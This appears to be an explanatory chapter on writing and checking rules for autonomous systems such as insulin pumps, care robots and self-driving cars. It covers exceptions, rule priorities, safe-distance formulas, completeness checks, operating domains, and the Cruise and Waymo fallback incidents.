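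A rule that uses "unless" can seem to specify more than it does. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to mean that the curtains stay closed if the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that this is only implied, because a speaker can withdraw it without contradiction by adding "and if the user is undressed, it depends". Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they take the sentence to mean only that the robot opens the curtains if the user is *not* undressed. Likewise, "Stop the insulin unless it has been off for two hours" gives no instruction to restart it. SLEEC rules use the words "in which case" to specify what to do when the exception applies.

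Suppose the pump's developers add an exception to the two-hour limit, for a wearer who may be unconscious:

> When glucose is low, stop the insulin, unless it has been off for two hours, in which case restart it, unless glucose is still falling, in which case keep it off and sound an alarm.

Troquard and colleagues translate rules of this form into ordinary logic by writing each exception into the conditions. A rule with *n* exceptions becomes *n* + 1 rules without any. For the pump there are three (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

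1. low ∧ ¬two hours → stop
2. low ∧ two hours ∧ ¬falling → restart
3. low ∧ two hours ∧ falling → keep off and sound alarm

In this translation, the alarm sounds only after two hours. But *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SLEEC in which the outermost true exception determines the response. If glucose is low and falling after ten minutes, the alarm exception is already true, so the alarm sounds then. Troquard and colleagues mention this grouping in a footnote as a possible alternative. It makes no difference for the curtains, because the final exception leads to the same action as the basic rule, but for the pump it determines whether someone comes to help two hours earlier. Developers who use SLEEC should therefore check which reading their software follows.

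*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with "if … then … else", which programmers know well. This works only if the conditions are in the right order. The paper's general form tests the original trigger first, and tests the exceptions only if the trigger is false. With the user's request as the trigger, the robot would open the curtains for anyone who asked, dressed or not. The paper's version of the curtain rule avoids this by first testing whether the user is dressed. But it leaves out the request, so read literally, it has the robot open the curtains whenever the user is dressed. A safer translation tests the request first and then the exceptions, starting with the last.

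Even a clearly worded exception can have unintended effects. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes if it finds someone on the floor. To respect the person's autonomy, the original rule forbade the call for those four minutes unless the person agreed. But an unconscious person can't agree, so the exception blocked help for the people who needed it most. The researchers changed the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot now also has to be able to check whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

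The same article summarizes how the finished robot enforces the repaired rule, but the summary describes the ban as applying unless the person agrees and omits responsiveness. A programmer who worked from that summary would reintroduce the original fault. It is safer to keep one authoritative version of each rule and generate the others from it with software.

### The qualification problem

Somebody eventually noticed the exception for the unconscious person, but the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that there will always be more exceptions. In *Circumscription* (1980), he gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. People can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and they will still think of new ones. Nobody can list all the conditions under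 which an action will work as intended, which McCarthy called the *qualification problem*.

The pump has the same problem. Stopping the insulin raises the wearer's glucose only if the pump's motor actually stops, the earlier doses weren't too large, and the wearer hasn't also injected insulin with a pen. There are always more conditions to add, so a pump that had to confirm them all before acting would never act.

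McCarthy proposed reasoning by default. A person assumes that a boat will work unless something they know implies that it won't, and abandons the assumption if they find a hole in the hull. He developed a logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Defeasible rules apply a similar idea to behaviour. For example, an insulin pump following such a rule stops delivery without first ruling out every exception. These rules make it easier to add exceptions later, but the system can respond only to exceptions that someone has written down and that it can detect.

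The conditions under which an action is *right* are probably just as hard to list. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. One of the open problems they identify is how to decide when a set of exceptions is sufficient.

### Priorities between rules

Exceptions settle what happens within one rule, but two rules can also conflict. The care robot had to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded just after someone had fallen and refused help, the four-minute ban blocked the call. Calinescu and colleagues solved this by shortening the ban to one minute. The robot can then call in time, but it also respects a refusal for only one minute when there is no fire. If the smoke rule outranked the ban instead, the robot could call during a fire and otherwise respect a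 refusal for the full four minutes.

Traffic rules often conflict, which makes ranking them attractive. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that these rules have many exceptions, and that which rules conflict depends on the context. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Andrea Censi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to rank them. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to a possible course of events for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that the other option breaks more badly. A car that can't obey every rule therefore breaks the least important ones first.

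Suppose a van is parked for ten minutes in a self-driving car's lane, on a road with a solid line down the middle, and the car has four rules, from most to least important: don't hit anyone, leave at least one metre when passing, don't stay blocked for more than 30 seconds, and don't cross a solid line.

| Option | Collision | Shortfall in clearance | Time blocked beyond 30 seconds | Distance over the line |
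|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once, into the path of an oncoming car | Yes | None | None | 25 m |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | 0.7 m | None | None |
| Wait until the van leaves | No | None | 570 s | None |
| Wait 20 seconds for a gap, then cross | No | None | None | 25 m |

The comparison starts with the most important rule. Crossing at once is rejected because it would cause a collision, squeezing past because it would leave too little clearance, and waiting for the van to move because of the delay. The car should therefore wait for a gap and then cross the line. If the developers had ranked staying behind the solid line above avoiding delay, the car would have waited behind the van for ten minutes.

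The 30-second allowance matters as much as the ranking. In a strict ranking, no amount of compliance with a lower rule can make up for breaking a higher one. If the rule against being blocked counted every second, the car would cross a solid line to avoid waiting one second behind a driver who had stopped for a pedestrian. The allowance is a crude way to distinguish an obstruction from ordinary traffic. The rule on collisions needs a similar allowance. If it measured the probability of a collision, any drive would break it slightly, so the ranking would always favor staying parked.

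The UK Highway Code handles the same situation with an exception. Drivers may cross a solid white line, if necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Such an exception is easy to review because it states exactly when it applies, but it doesn't cover a fallen tree. The ranking does, though it may also permit a crossing that nobody had in mind. Censi and colleagues don't require developers to rank every pair of rules, so developers can leave a disputed pair unranked until someone with the authority ranks it.

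Another approach is to give each requirement a numerical reward. *Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) describes a robot waiter that earns a reward for each requirement it meets, and software finds the behaviour with the highest expected total. One requirement, worth 100 points, is that the robot stay in the dining room if a table has asked to order, unless it has already taken the order. Here "unless" ends the duty without replacing it with another. Rewards allow compromises that a strict ranking rules out, such as accepting slightly cold food to save a lot of battery power.

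When rules are weighted with points, small benefits can add up to outweigh a serious harm. If the software loses 1,000 points for a collision and one point for each second of delay, it will choose a guaranteed collision over a 1,001-second wait. It seems best to rank the rules that protect people and use points for convenience.

### Numbers in conditions

A UK Highway Code rule quoted by Abeywickrama and colleagues says that drivers who have overtaken someone should return to the left promptly without cutting in. A driving instructor can show a learner how close is too close, but a self-driving car needs a numerical limit. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such limits in 2017 in a model called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS). Sogokon and colleagues list its five principles, which include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting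 in recklessly.

For one car following another, RSS assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as it can be relied on to do. The safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car, *t* the response time, *a* the rear car's acceleration during that time, *b* its minimum braking and *B* the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

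Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking figures are 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. The calculation has three parts:

- Before it responds, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
- The front car needs 20² / 16, or 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At this speed, that is a two-second gap, the minimum the Highway Code advises on a dry road.

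If a slippery road halves both braking figures, the rear car needs about 110 metres to stop after it responds and the front car needs 50, so the safe distance rises to about 70 metres. A car with a fixed gap of 40 metres would then break the rule, although it would satisfy it on a dry road. The condition of the road is therefore part of the rule, even if the rule is written only as "keep a safe distance".

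Halving both figures assumes that both cars are on the same surface. If the rear car is on ice while the front car is on dry road, only the rear car's braking figure falls, and the distance is about 95 metres. A car that can't tell how slippery the road is should arguably use the low figure for itself and the high one for the car in front. Few developers would want a car to always leave that much space, so better information about the road also makes the car more useful.

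The formula also contains a judgement about responsibility. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS is meant to keep the self-driving car from causing an accident, rather than to prevent all accidents. A car can keep the correct distance from the vehicle in front and still be hit by someone else. One of the five principles does require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, but a reviewer who checked only the distance would be assessing blame, which is only part of assessing safety.

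The pump's numbers also depend on circumstances, because the same dose affects people differently. Zhou and colleagues left most of the thresholds in their rules blank and had software learn them for each patient from simulations with deliberate faults. They tested the resulting rules on 20 simulated patients, using them as a safety monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. The monitor predicted hazards more accurately than several others, including one with the same rules but no learned thresholds, and its corrections prevented 54 per cent of the hazards. The simulations covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, so the learned thresholds may not suit someone who has just eaten or exercised. Developers should record the conditions behind each threshold next to it, because the finished rule shows only a limit such as "below 70".

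## Checking the rules for gaps and contradictions

A doctor can review one rule for an insulin pump and find nothing wrong with it, but many faults lie in how rules combine. Two tests find many of these faults. Each rule has a *guard*, which is the condition under which it applies, and a response. For guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, the tests are (∨ means "or"):

- coverage: *g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ is true in every circumstance;
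- no conflict: *g*ᵢ ∧ *g*ⱼ is false in every circumstance if rules *i* and *j* have different responses.

The first test finds gaps in the rules and the second finds contradictions. Rewording the rules can remove a contradiction caused by careless writing, but not one where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous.

The tests suit a system that needs exactly one response in each circumstance. If some rules only permit actions, two of them can apply together without conflict, because rules conflict only when one requires what another forbids.

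### Three rules for a reactor

A published example happens to contain both faults. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1999), in *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction*, describe a simplified control system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor. The water pressure can be too low, permitted or high, and an override can block the injection. In one passage, the printed rules amount to this:

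1. If the pressure is high or too low, injection is off.
2. If the pressure is too low and the override is on, injection is off.
3. If the pressure is too low and the override is off, injection is on.

Three pressures and two override settings make six circumstances.

| Pressure | Override | Rules that apply | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Off | 1 | Off |
| High | On | 1 | Off |
| Permitted | Off | None | Not specified |
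| Permitted | On | None | Not specified |
| Too low | Off | 1 and 3 | Both off and on |
| Too low | On | 1 and 2 | Off |

No rule applies at permitted pressure. The reactor needs coolant when the pressure is too low and nobody has overridden the system, but in that case rule 1 turns the injection off while rule 3 turns it on. Rules 1 and 2 also overlap, but this is harmless because they have the same response. The SCR tables forbid even harmless overlaps.

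This is almost certainly a misprint, since Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer state that exactly one guard is true at each step. Changing "too low" to "permitted" in rule 1 removes the gap and both overlaps. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the rules, but a table with six rows makes it obvious.

The tests don't determine which repair is right. Someone could instead limit rule 1 to high pressure and add "If the pressure is permitted, injection is on". That version also passes both tests, but it injects coolant when the pressure is normal.

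### Checking without listing every state

Six rows were enough because the rules mention only the pressure band and the override. The full system has 16,008 possible states, because its water pressure can take 2,001 values and the override and two switches have two settings each. For a larger system, listing every state is impractical. A weapons control panel that Heitmeyer's group studied has 74 inputs, and the 35 that are yes-or-no have about 34 billion combinations on their own.

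Mats Heimdahl and Leveson avoided such a list in the mid-1990s when they checked the requirements for TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. Leveson's group had developed the specification language RSML while writing those requirements, as she explains in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000). A specification in RSML consists of states and the conditions for moving between them. Heimdahl and Leveson applied the two tests directly to those conditions, one part of the specification at a time, without generating the states that the whole system could reach.

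The shortcut produces false alarms. In the reactor example, the override is cancelled when the pressure becomes high and can be set only at lower pressures, so it is never on at high pressure. If no rule covered that combination, a checker that examined only the guards would still report a gap.

Software that can't do arithmetic also raises false alarms. A checker that treats "above 2,000 feet" and "below 1,000 feet" as unrelated facts will report a conflict for an aircraft that is both, which is impossible. Heimdahl and Leveson's first tool treated comparisons this way and produced many false reports, so later versions added software that could reason about them. Too many false alarms are dangerous because reviewers may dismiss a real conflict along with the false ones.

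Developers can suppress a false alarm by declaring the combination impossible. They should record that as an assumption, because a stuck switch or corrupted memory might still produce the combination. For a reactor, it may be simpler to write the extra rule.

### Criteria for what to include

A set of rules can pass the coverage test even if nobody has considered every case. Jaffe and Leveson (1989) point out in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* that as few as two requirements can pass it. For example, consider "If glucose is below 70, stop the insulin; otherwise deliver it." The word "otherwise" covers every remaining case, including those nobody considered, so read literally, the rule makes the pump deliver insulin when the sensor has fallen off.

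The coverage test finds more gaps when the writer states more assumptions in the guards. If one rule applies when an input is above 5, the test requires a second rule for values of 5 or less and a third for when no value arrives. It doesn't require rules for cases that violate an unstated assumption. Jaffe and Leveson describe American air traffic control software that British controllers began to use. Its designers had not allowed for zero longitude, so the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. If the designers had written down the range of longitudes they expected, the test would have required a response to values outside it.

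Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues therefore drew up criteria for what every specification of a control system should include. There were 26 at first, based partly on Jaffe's dissertation and partly on past accidents. By 2000 the list had grown to about 60, and many of the additions concerned the way people interact with automation. Three of the criteria ensure that the software always has a defined response:

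- every state has a behaviour for every possible input;
- the conditions for leaving each state together cover every case;
- every state has a behaviour for when no input arrives within a given time.

*Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, lists sixteen questions, which the software engineer Robyn Lutz put into plain English. Several would expose gaps in the insulin pump's rules.

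| What the specification must cover | Question for the insulin pump |
|---|---|
| Values out of range | What does the pump do with a reading of 0 or 2,000 mg/dL? |
| Inputs that never arrive | When does the 20-minute count for a lost signal begin? |
| Inputs that arrive when they shouldn't | What if a reading comes from a sensor that the wearer has just replaced? |
| Old data | How old can a reading be before the pump must stop using it? |
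| Inputs and timers from before start-up | Does the two-hour limit carry over if the pump restarts? |
| Recovery that comes too soon | How many good readings does the pump need before it trusts the sensor again? |
| Feedback on the effect of an action | What if glucose keeps falling after the pump has stopped the insulin? |

The question about start-up is especially important because, as Leveson writes, most accidents occur during start-up, shutdown or a change between modes of operation. Suppose the pump has kept the insulin off for 110 minutes when its software restarts. If the timer begins again at zero, the insulin can stay off for another two hours, for a total of 230 minutes, without the timer ever exceeding its two-hour limit. Someone reading a rule that mentions only glucose and the timer wouldn't see this problem.

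The criteria are useful because serious faults often survive until late in development. A summary of Lutz's work on two NASA spacecraft, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), gives 87 safety-related software errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. Testing caught these errors before the spacecraft were in use, but finding them in the requirements would have been cheaper.

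Evidence that the criteria find such faults comes mostly from the people who developed them. Leveson reports that experiments on American and Japanese spacecraft supported using the criteria to detect information that engineers commonly omit. Engineers also turned them into checklists for radar systems, the Japanese module of the Space Station and reviews of medical devices. *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family* extended a similar checklist and applied it to flight displays for commercial aircraft. This is good evidence that engineers find the criteria worth using, but it doesn't show how many omissions the criteria miss.

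According to Leveson, industry found the criteria very useful but difficult to apply as a checklist. So she designed SpecTRM-RL, a specification language with many of the criteria built in, so that writers have to include the required information or software can detect that it is missing. She doubts that formal notation is enough by itself, because the idea that it exposes incompleteness had never been tested experimentally and she had seen many formal specifications that omitted extremely important information.

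### What the SCR tools found

The US Naval Research Laboratory built software that applies the coverage and conflict tests to SCR tables. *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) describes its use on the International Space Station, whose software was to run on more than 45 flight computers. Easterbrook and Callahan worked with a team that checked the requirements independently of the developers. They studied the rules for detecting and recovering from faults on the bus, the data link that carries commands between computers.

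The first difficulty was getting the rules into tables. One requirement was well over 100 words long and combined "and" with "or" ambiguously. Easterbrook and Callahan gave it to four people who had experience with such tables, two of them experts in the subject, and received four different tables. They worked out the most likely meaning by discussing each difference. The result matched none of the four tables, so if it was right, all four people had misread the requirement.

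They next merged the tables for six requirements and ran the checker, which found that every pair of rows overlapped. In one row, for example, the computer switched to the other bus if it hadn't already switched during the current time frame. In another, it reset the channel under the same condition if bus switching was also disabled and channel resets were allowed. Whenever the second row applied, so did the first, and the computer would have to switch buses while switching was disabled.

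The developers had designed the recovery as steps to be tried in order. The prose left out the order, so each step looked like an independent rule. Someone who already knew the order could easily read it into the text.

The checker had found a real fault, but the independent team had already identified it and recommended stating the order explicitly. Before the analysis ended, the developers issued a simpler draft that corrected the overlaps and removed at least half the conditions. Easterbrook and Callahan concluded that the translation had been more valuable than the finished tables. This suggests that any project could check an important rule inexpensively by having several people translate it separately and comparing the results before running any software.

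Developers who use language models to turn prose into formal rules can have several models translate each requirement and treat any difference between the translations as a sign of ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence that the requirement is clear, because models trained on similar text may share a misreading. A logic solver is better than a language model for testing coverage and conflicts, because it can prove that the rules leave no gap among the listed variables, while a language model may miss one.

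The checker found more problems in the requirements for the weapons control panel, which operators use to prepare weapons for launch. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) translated a contractor's requirements, which had 258 variables, into SCR tables. The checker reported a few missing cases and numerous inconsistencies in how the document defined and used its variables. Nearly all of these came from the original document, which the researchers considered unusually precise.

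A different kind of test found the most serious fault. The contractor had also listed six safety properties that the panel must always satisfy. The researchers checked the tables against these properties using a *model checker*, which searches a system's possible behaviour for violations. To make the search manageable, they removed variables irrelevant to the property and replaced detailed values with broader ones. The model checker found a sequence of events that violated one of the properties and could have damaged the weapons system. Coverage and conflict tests are not designed to find this kind of fault because they don't check whether a response is correct.

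The whole exercise took slightly more than one person-week, a small effort to prevent such damage. In another project, engineers at the avionics company Rockwell-Collins found 24 errors, many of them serious, in the requirements for an example flight guidance system. They used the SCR editor, checker and simulator together, so the figure doesn't show how many the checker would have found alone. It also doesn't show how many errors remained.

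### Rules with deadlines

Row-by-row tests can miss conflicts that depend on timing. In the first version of the care robot's SLEEC rules, a person's refusal blocked a call for help for four minutes, while a smoke alarm required a call within two. If the alarm sounds one minute after the refusal, the robot must call by minute three but may not call until minute four. If it sounds three minutes after the refusal, the robot has until minute five, so it can obey both rules by waiting one minute. A table with columns for "refused help" and "smoke alarm" would show the same row in both cases, so checkers for SLEEC rules have to examine the order and timing of events. They can find the conflict in the first case, but they would find none in the second, even though the robot delays reporting a fire.

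Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict when the alarm comes after the refusal, but a subtler conflict remains when the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot postpones its call, and 90 seconds after the alarm it finds someone on the floor who refuses help. Read literally, the new ban lasts until 150 seconds after the alarm, but the call is due by 120. A robot that had called at once would have obeyed both rules. A rule set like this is safe only for a system that acts before later events can make it impossible to obey every rule.

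The rules in a set may not contradict each other outright, yet no system may be able to follow them all in every situation. For example, the pump can satisfy both its strict rule for stopping the insulin and its two-hour limit on a day when glucose never stays low for long. But the pump doesn't control the wearer's glucose, and a long spell of low glucose forces it to break one of the rules. Engineers call requirements *realizable* if some system could satisfy them whatever its surroundings do. NASA's FRET can check for this, which is a stricter test than searching for one sequence of events that satisfies every rule.

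For an autonomous system, realizability is usually the more useful test, because developers can choose what the system does but not the weather or how other drivers behave. If a rule set fails the test only because of circumstances that can't occur, developers can add an assumption that rules those circumstances out. They should be cautious, since an assumption such as "glucose never stays low for two hours" would let the pump's rules pass by ignoring the patients who most need attention.

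### Variables that are missing altogether

All these tests cover only the variables that somebody chose to include in the rules. Jaffe and Leveson mention an aircraft that was standing on the runway when a test pilot gave the command to raise the landing gear. The computer raised it, and the aircraft was damaged. Suppose its rules were "If the pilot commands it, raise the gear" and "If not, leave the gear as it is". These rules cover every case and never conflict. But they leave out whether the aircraft is on the ground, and a table of the two rules wouldn't show the omission.

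Adding the variable doesn't make the checker report a fault either. The two rows become four, but the old rules already give an answer for each, including "raise the gear" for a command given on the ground. A developer who adds a variable therefore has to judge the affected rows again, even if they all have answers.

People are also poor at noticing what a description omits. Leveson cites experiments in which people who received an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who received none, because they relied on it as if it were complete. In one experiment with fault trees, even experts failed to use information that was missing from the diagram, although they could have been expected to know it. A table that has passed an automatic check may well encourage the same mistake.

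The criteria can sometimes lead beyond the chosen variables. One item on the checklist is whether the software uses all the data that its sensors provide. If it doesn't, the specification has probably left out a function. An aircraft would fail this test if it had a weight sensor on its landing gear but no rule that used the sensor's signal. Heitmeyer and colleagues found nine unused inputs and one undefined output on the weapons panel. They didn't know enough about the weapons to correct these, but they knew what to ask the contractor.

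Other omissions are noticeable because one function implies another. If software warns an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, Jaffe and Leveson expect a second message when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. They also consider a requirement complete only if the output must occur when its conditions hold and must not occur otherwise. For the landing gear, the writer would have to list everything that must be true whenever the gear goes up, including the obvious condition that the aircraft is in the air.

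Hazard analysis can find more gaps because analysts derive the variables from the hazards. A hazard such as "the gear retracts on the ground" would have led them to the missing variable. Leveson wants specifications to link each requirement to the hazard analysis in both directions, so that a reviewer can see which hazards have no rule. The checklist also includes a search for inputs whose loss could lead to a hazardous state or prevent recovery from one.

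All of these methods need a starting point, such as an unused signal, a warning or a known hazard. Jaffe and Leveson therefore distinguish internal completeness, which an analyst can judge from the requirements themselves, from external completeness, which depends on what the system is for. Suppose an autopilot is meant to control the throttle as well as the wings and tail, but its makers forgot to write this down. The remaining rules can still be internally complete, and only someone who knows the autopilot's purpose can tell that the throttle is missing.

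Leveson remarks that the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself. In practice, she wants a specification to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour with respect to the properties that the designers and customers care about. For a safety-critical system, those properties include the constraints from its hazard analysis. Developers who call their rules complete should therefore list the variables, assumptions and hazards they used, so that reviewers can check both the lists and the rules for gaps.

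## Specifying behaviour for circumstances nobody listed

A system may have no guidance in a circumstance that nobody listed, even if its rules cover every listed one. The developers' list may be nearly complete for a quiet office, but not for a city street.

Hawkins and colleagues draw scenarios as overlapping areas. One contains every scenario that could happen in the real world, and a smaller one contains those somebody has thought of. The operating domain overlaps both. It excludes many scenarios but still contains some that nobody has thought of. Developers should make this unknown part as small as they can.

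Known conditions outside a system's domain are easier to deal with than unlisted scenarios inside it. If a farm robot's domain excludes snow, its developers can have it check for snow and change its behaviour when snow falls. But in an unlisted scenario inside the domain, the weather, place and speed are all within the declared limits, so the system keeps following its ordinary rules. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want systems to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. Much of that depends on what the system does when its ordinary rules don't cover the situation.

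### Leaving the operating domain

Developers who follow the SACE guidance must show that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its domain as well as inside it. A system can leave its domain without any fault, as when a flash flood covers the road in front of a self-driving car. It may also fail to recognise the boundary, recognise it too late, or recognise it when nobody is available to take over.

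Developers start by describing conditions outside the ones they have specified. For example, a storm might blow a drone out to sea and cut its link to the base station. Landing is sensible over a field, but probably not over water. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine.

Next, the system must be able to recognise the boundary with the sensors it has, sometimes only indirectly. If a car's domain limits rain intensity, the car can use the rain sensor for its windscreen wipers and treat the switch to fast wiping as the limit. This is acceptable if fast wiping starts in lighter rain than the domain allows. Similarly, a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The margin allows for late or noisy readings, but developers should check that it also covers gusts. If the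 drone averages its readings, a 10 km/h wind with gusts of 25 km/h would be within the simpler limit but outside the domain.

Conditions near a boundary can also cross it repeatedly. On a waterway of varying width, an autonomous ship that steers itself only in wide channels might keep handing control to the crew and taking it back. One remedy is to treat the system as outside its domain for a minimum time after each boundary crossing.

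To control such transitions, developers draw a diagram with four states, in which the system is either inside or outside its domain and either operating autonomously or not. A system under human control should never start operating autonomously outside its domain. Handing control to a person should be safe if that person can take over in time. The ship can wrongly keep control in a channel that is too narrow, or give it up in a wide one when the crew aren't ready.

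The developers also choose a *minimum risk strategy*, which specifies how the system should respond outside its domain. Often the best response is to return to the domain, as a submersible that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car in extreme weather can't change the weather, so it needs another response. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", in which it points its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands.

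Finally, the developers verify that the system recognises the boundary and carries out the strategy. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the developers may also need simulation and analysis. They should record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's occupants and other road users bear that risk, while the engineers who build the car decide how much of it to accept.

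### Reduced operating domains

A system can lose an ability it needs while still inside its domain. Developers can prepare for this by defining a *reduced operating domain*, a set of extra limits that apply under stated conditions, often after a fault. For example, a driverless shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might be restricted to low speed.

The shuttle's speed limit depends on how far ahead it can detect obstacles. Suppose the short-range sensors detect obstacles 10 metres away, the shuttle responds in half a second, and it brakes at only 2 m/s² because passengers may be standing. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs ½*v* + *v*²/4 metres to stop. To stop within 10 metres, it can travel at no more than about 5.4 m/s, or 19 km/h. With long-range sensors that reach 60 metres, the limit would be about 52 km/h. Both figures assume that the obstacle is stationary, so the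 shuttle should go more slowly where cyclists may ride towards it.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a choice between narrowing the conditions a system operates in and narrowing what it does. In their example, a self-driving car reaches emergency roadworks. It can continue to drive itself at a lower maximum speed, or keep its normal speed but only handle staying in its lane, leaving everything else to the driver. It can also combine the two.

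Narrowing a system's capability leaves somebody else to do the rest of the work, so it is little use in a shuttle with no driver. Restricting the conditions in which the system operates works only if it can bring those conditions about. A shuttle can choose its speed, but a restriction to daylight doesn't help if its sensors fail halfway along the route at dusk.

The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) expects that one system may need several definitions of its domain and required behaviour, which developers combine to suit different faults and weather. For each mode, developers also list the equipment that must be free of faults. This list shows when a reduced domain applies, but it covers only equipment failures. In the following case, investigators found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

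### A fallback is also an action

Like any other action, a fallback such as stopping, landing or pulling over is safe only in some circumstances. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco because it carried out a fallback action in the wrong circumstance.

The fullest account is a filing by Cruise (2024) to a Californian regulator, which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and much of its published analysis is blacked out. But federal documents confirm the main events.

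At about 9.29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The car started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had started to brake by the time she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

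The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but for less than a tenth of a second. It then tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Just beforehand, the laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the adjacent lane. If the software had correctly identified a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the location. With a correct map, the same rule would probably have kept the car where it was.

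After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a person. Better recognition of people would therefore not have changed the car's response, according to the analysis in Cruise's filing. The software's rules evidently allowed the car to drive on after what it classified as a side impact with a person.

A context table like Thomas's for the train doors shows what such a rule needs to take into account:

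| Could someone be under the car? | Is the car exposed to traffic? | Stay in place | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | Safe if the path is clear |
| No | Yes | Another vehicle may hit the car | Safe if the path is clear |
| Yes | No | Safe | May drag the person |
| Yes | Yes | Another vehicle may hit the car | May drag the person |

The side of the impact is a poor substitute for the first column, because someone hit from the side can also end up under a wheel. In the last row, both options are hazardous, but on a city street with slow traffic, staying in place with the hazard lights on is better than risking dragging someone.

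The US Department of Justice, which charged Cruise over a false report about the crash, says more simply that the car moved because the system did not detect the pedestrian underneath. A side camera did capture her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The car finally stopped because of a rule for equipment faults. Cruise had five levels of *degraded state*, each with its own fallback. At the mildest level the car finished its shift, and at the most serious it stopped quickly in its lane. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from the other wheels' to trigger a degraded state that required an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later. Cruise ranked these states by how well the car could still drive, so a person trapped underneath affected the ranking only by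 disturbing a wheel.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company described the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions. Cruise said that a car with the new software would have stayed in place on 2 October. The company has since stopped operating, so experience on public roads won't show how well the new rule works.

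### When a whole fleet uses the same fallback

A fallback that suits one car can cause trouble if many cars use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

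Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation before it proceeds. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a burst and a backlog built up. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say how many cars waited or for how long, so it is hard to judge how much they added.

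A dark traffic light was therefore a listed circumstance, and Waymo believes its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The specification did not account for how many other cars would need confirmation at the same time.

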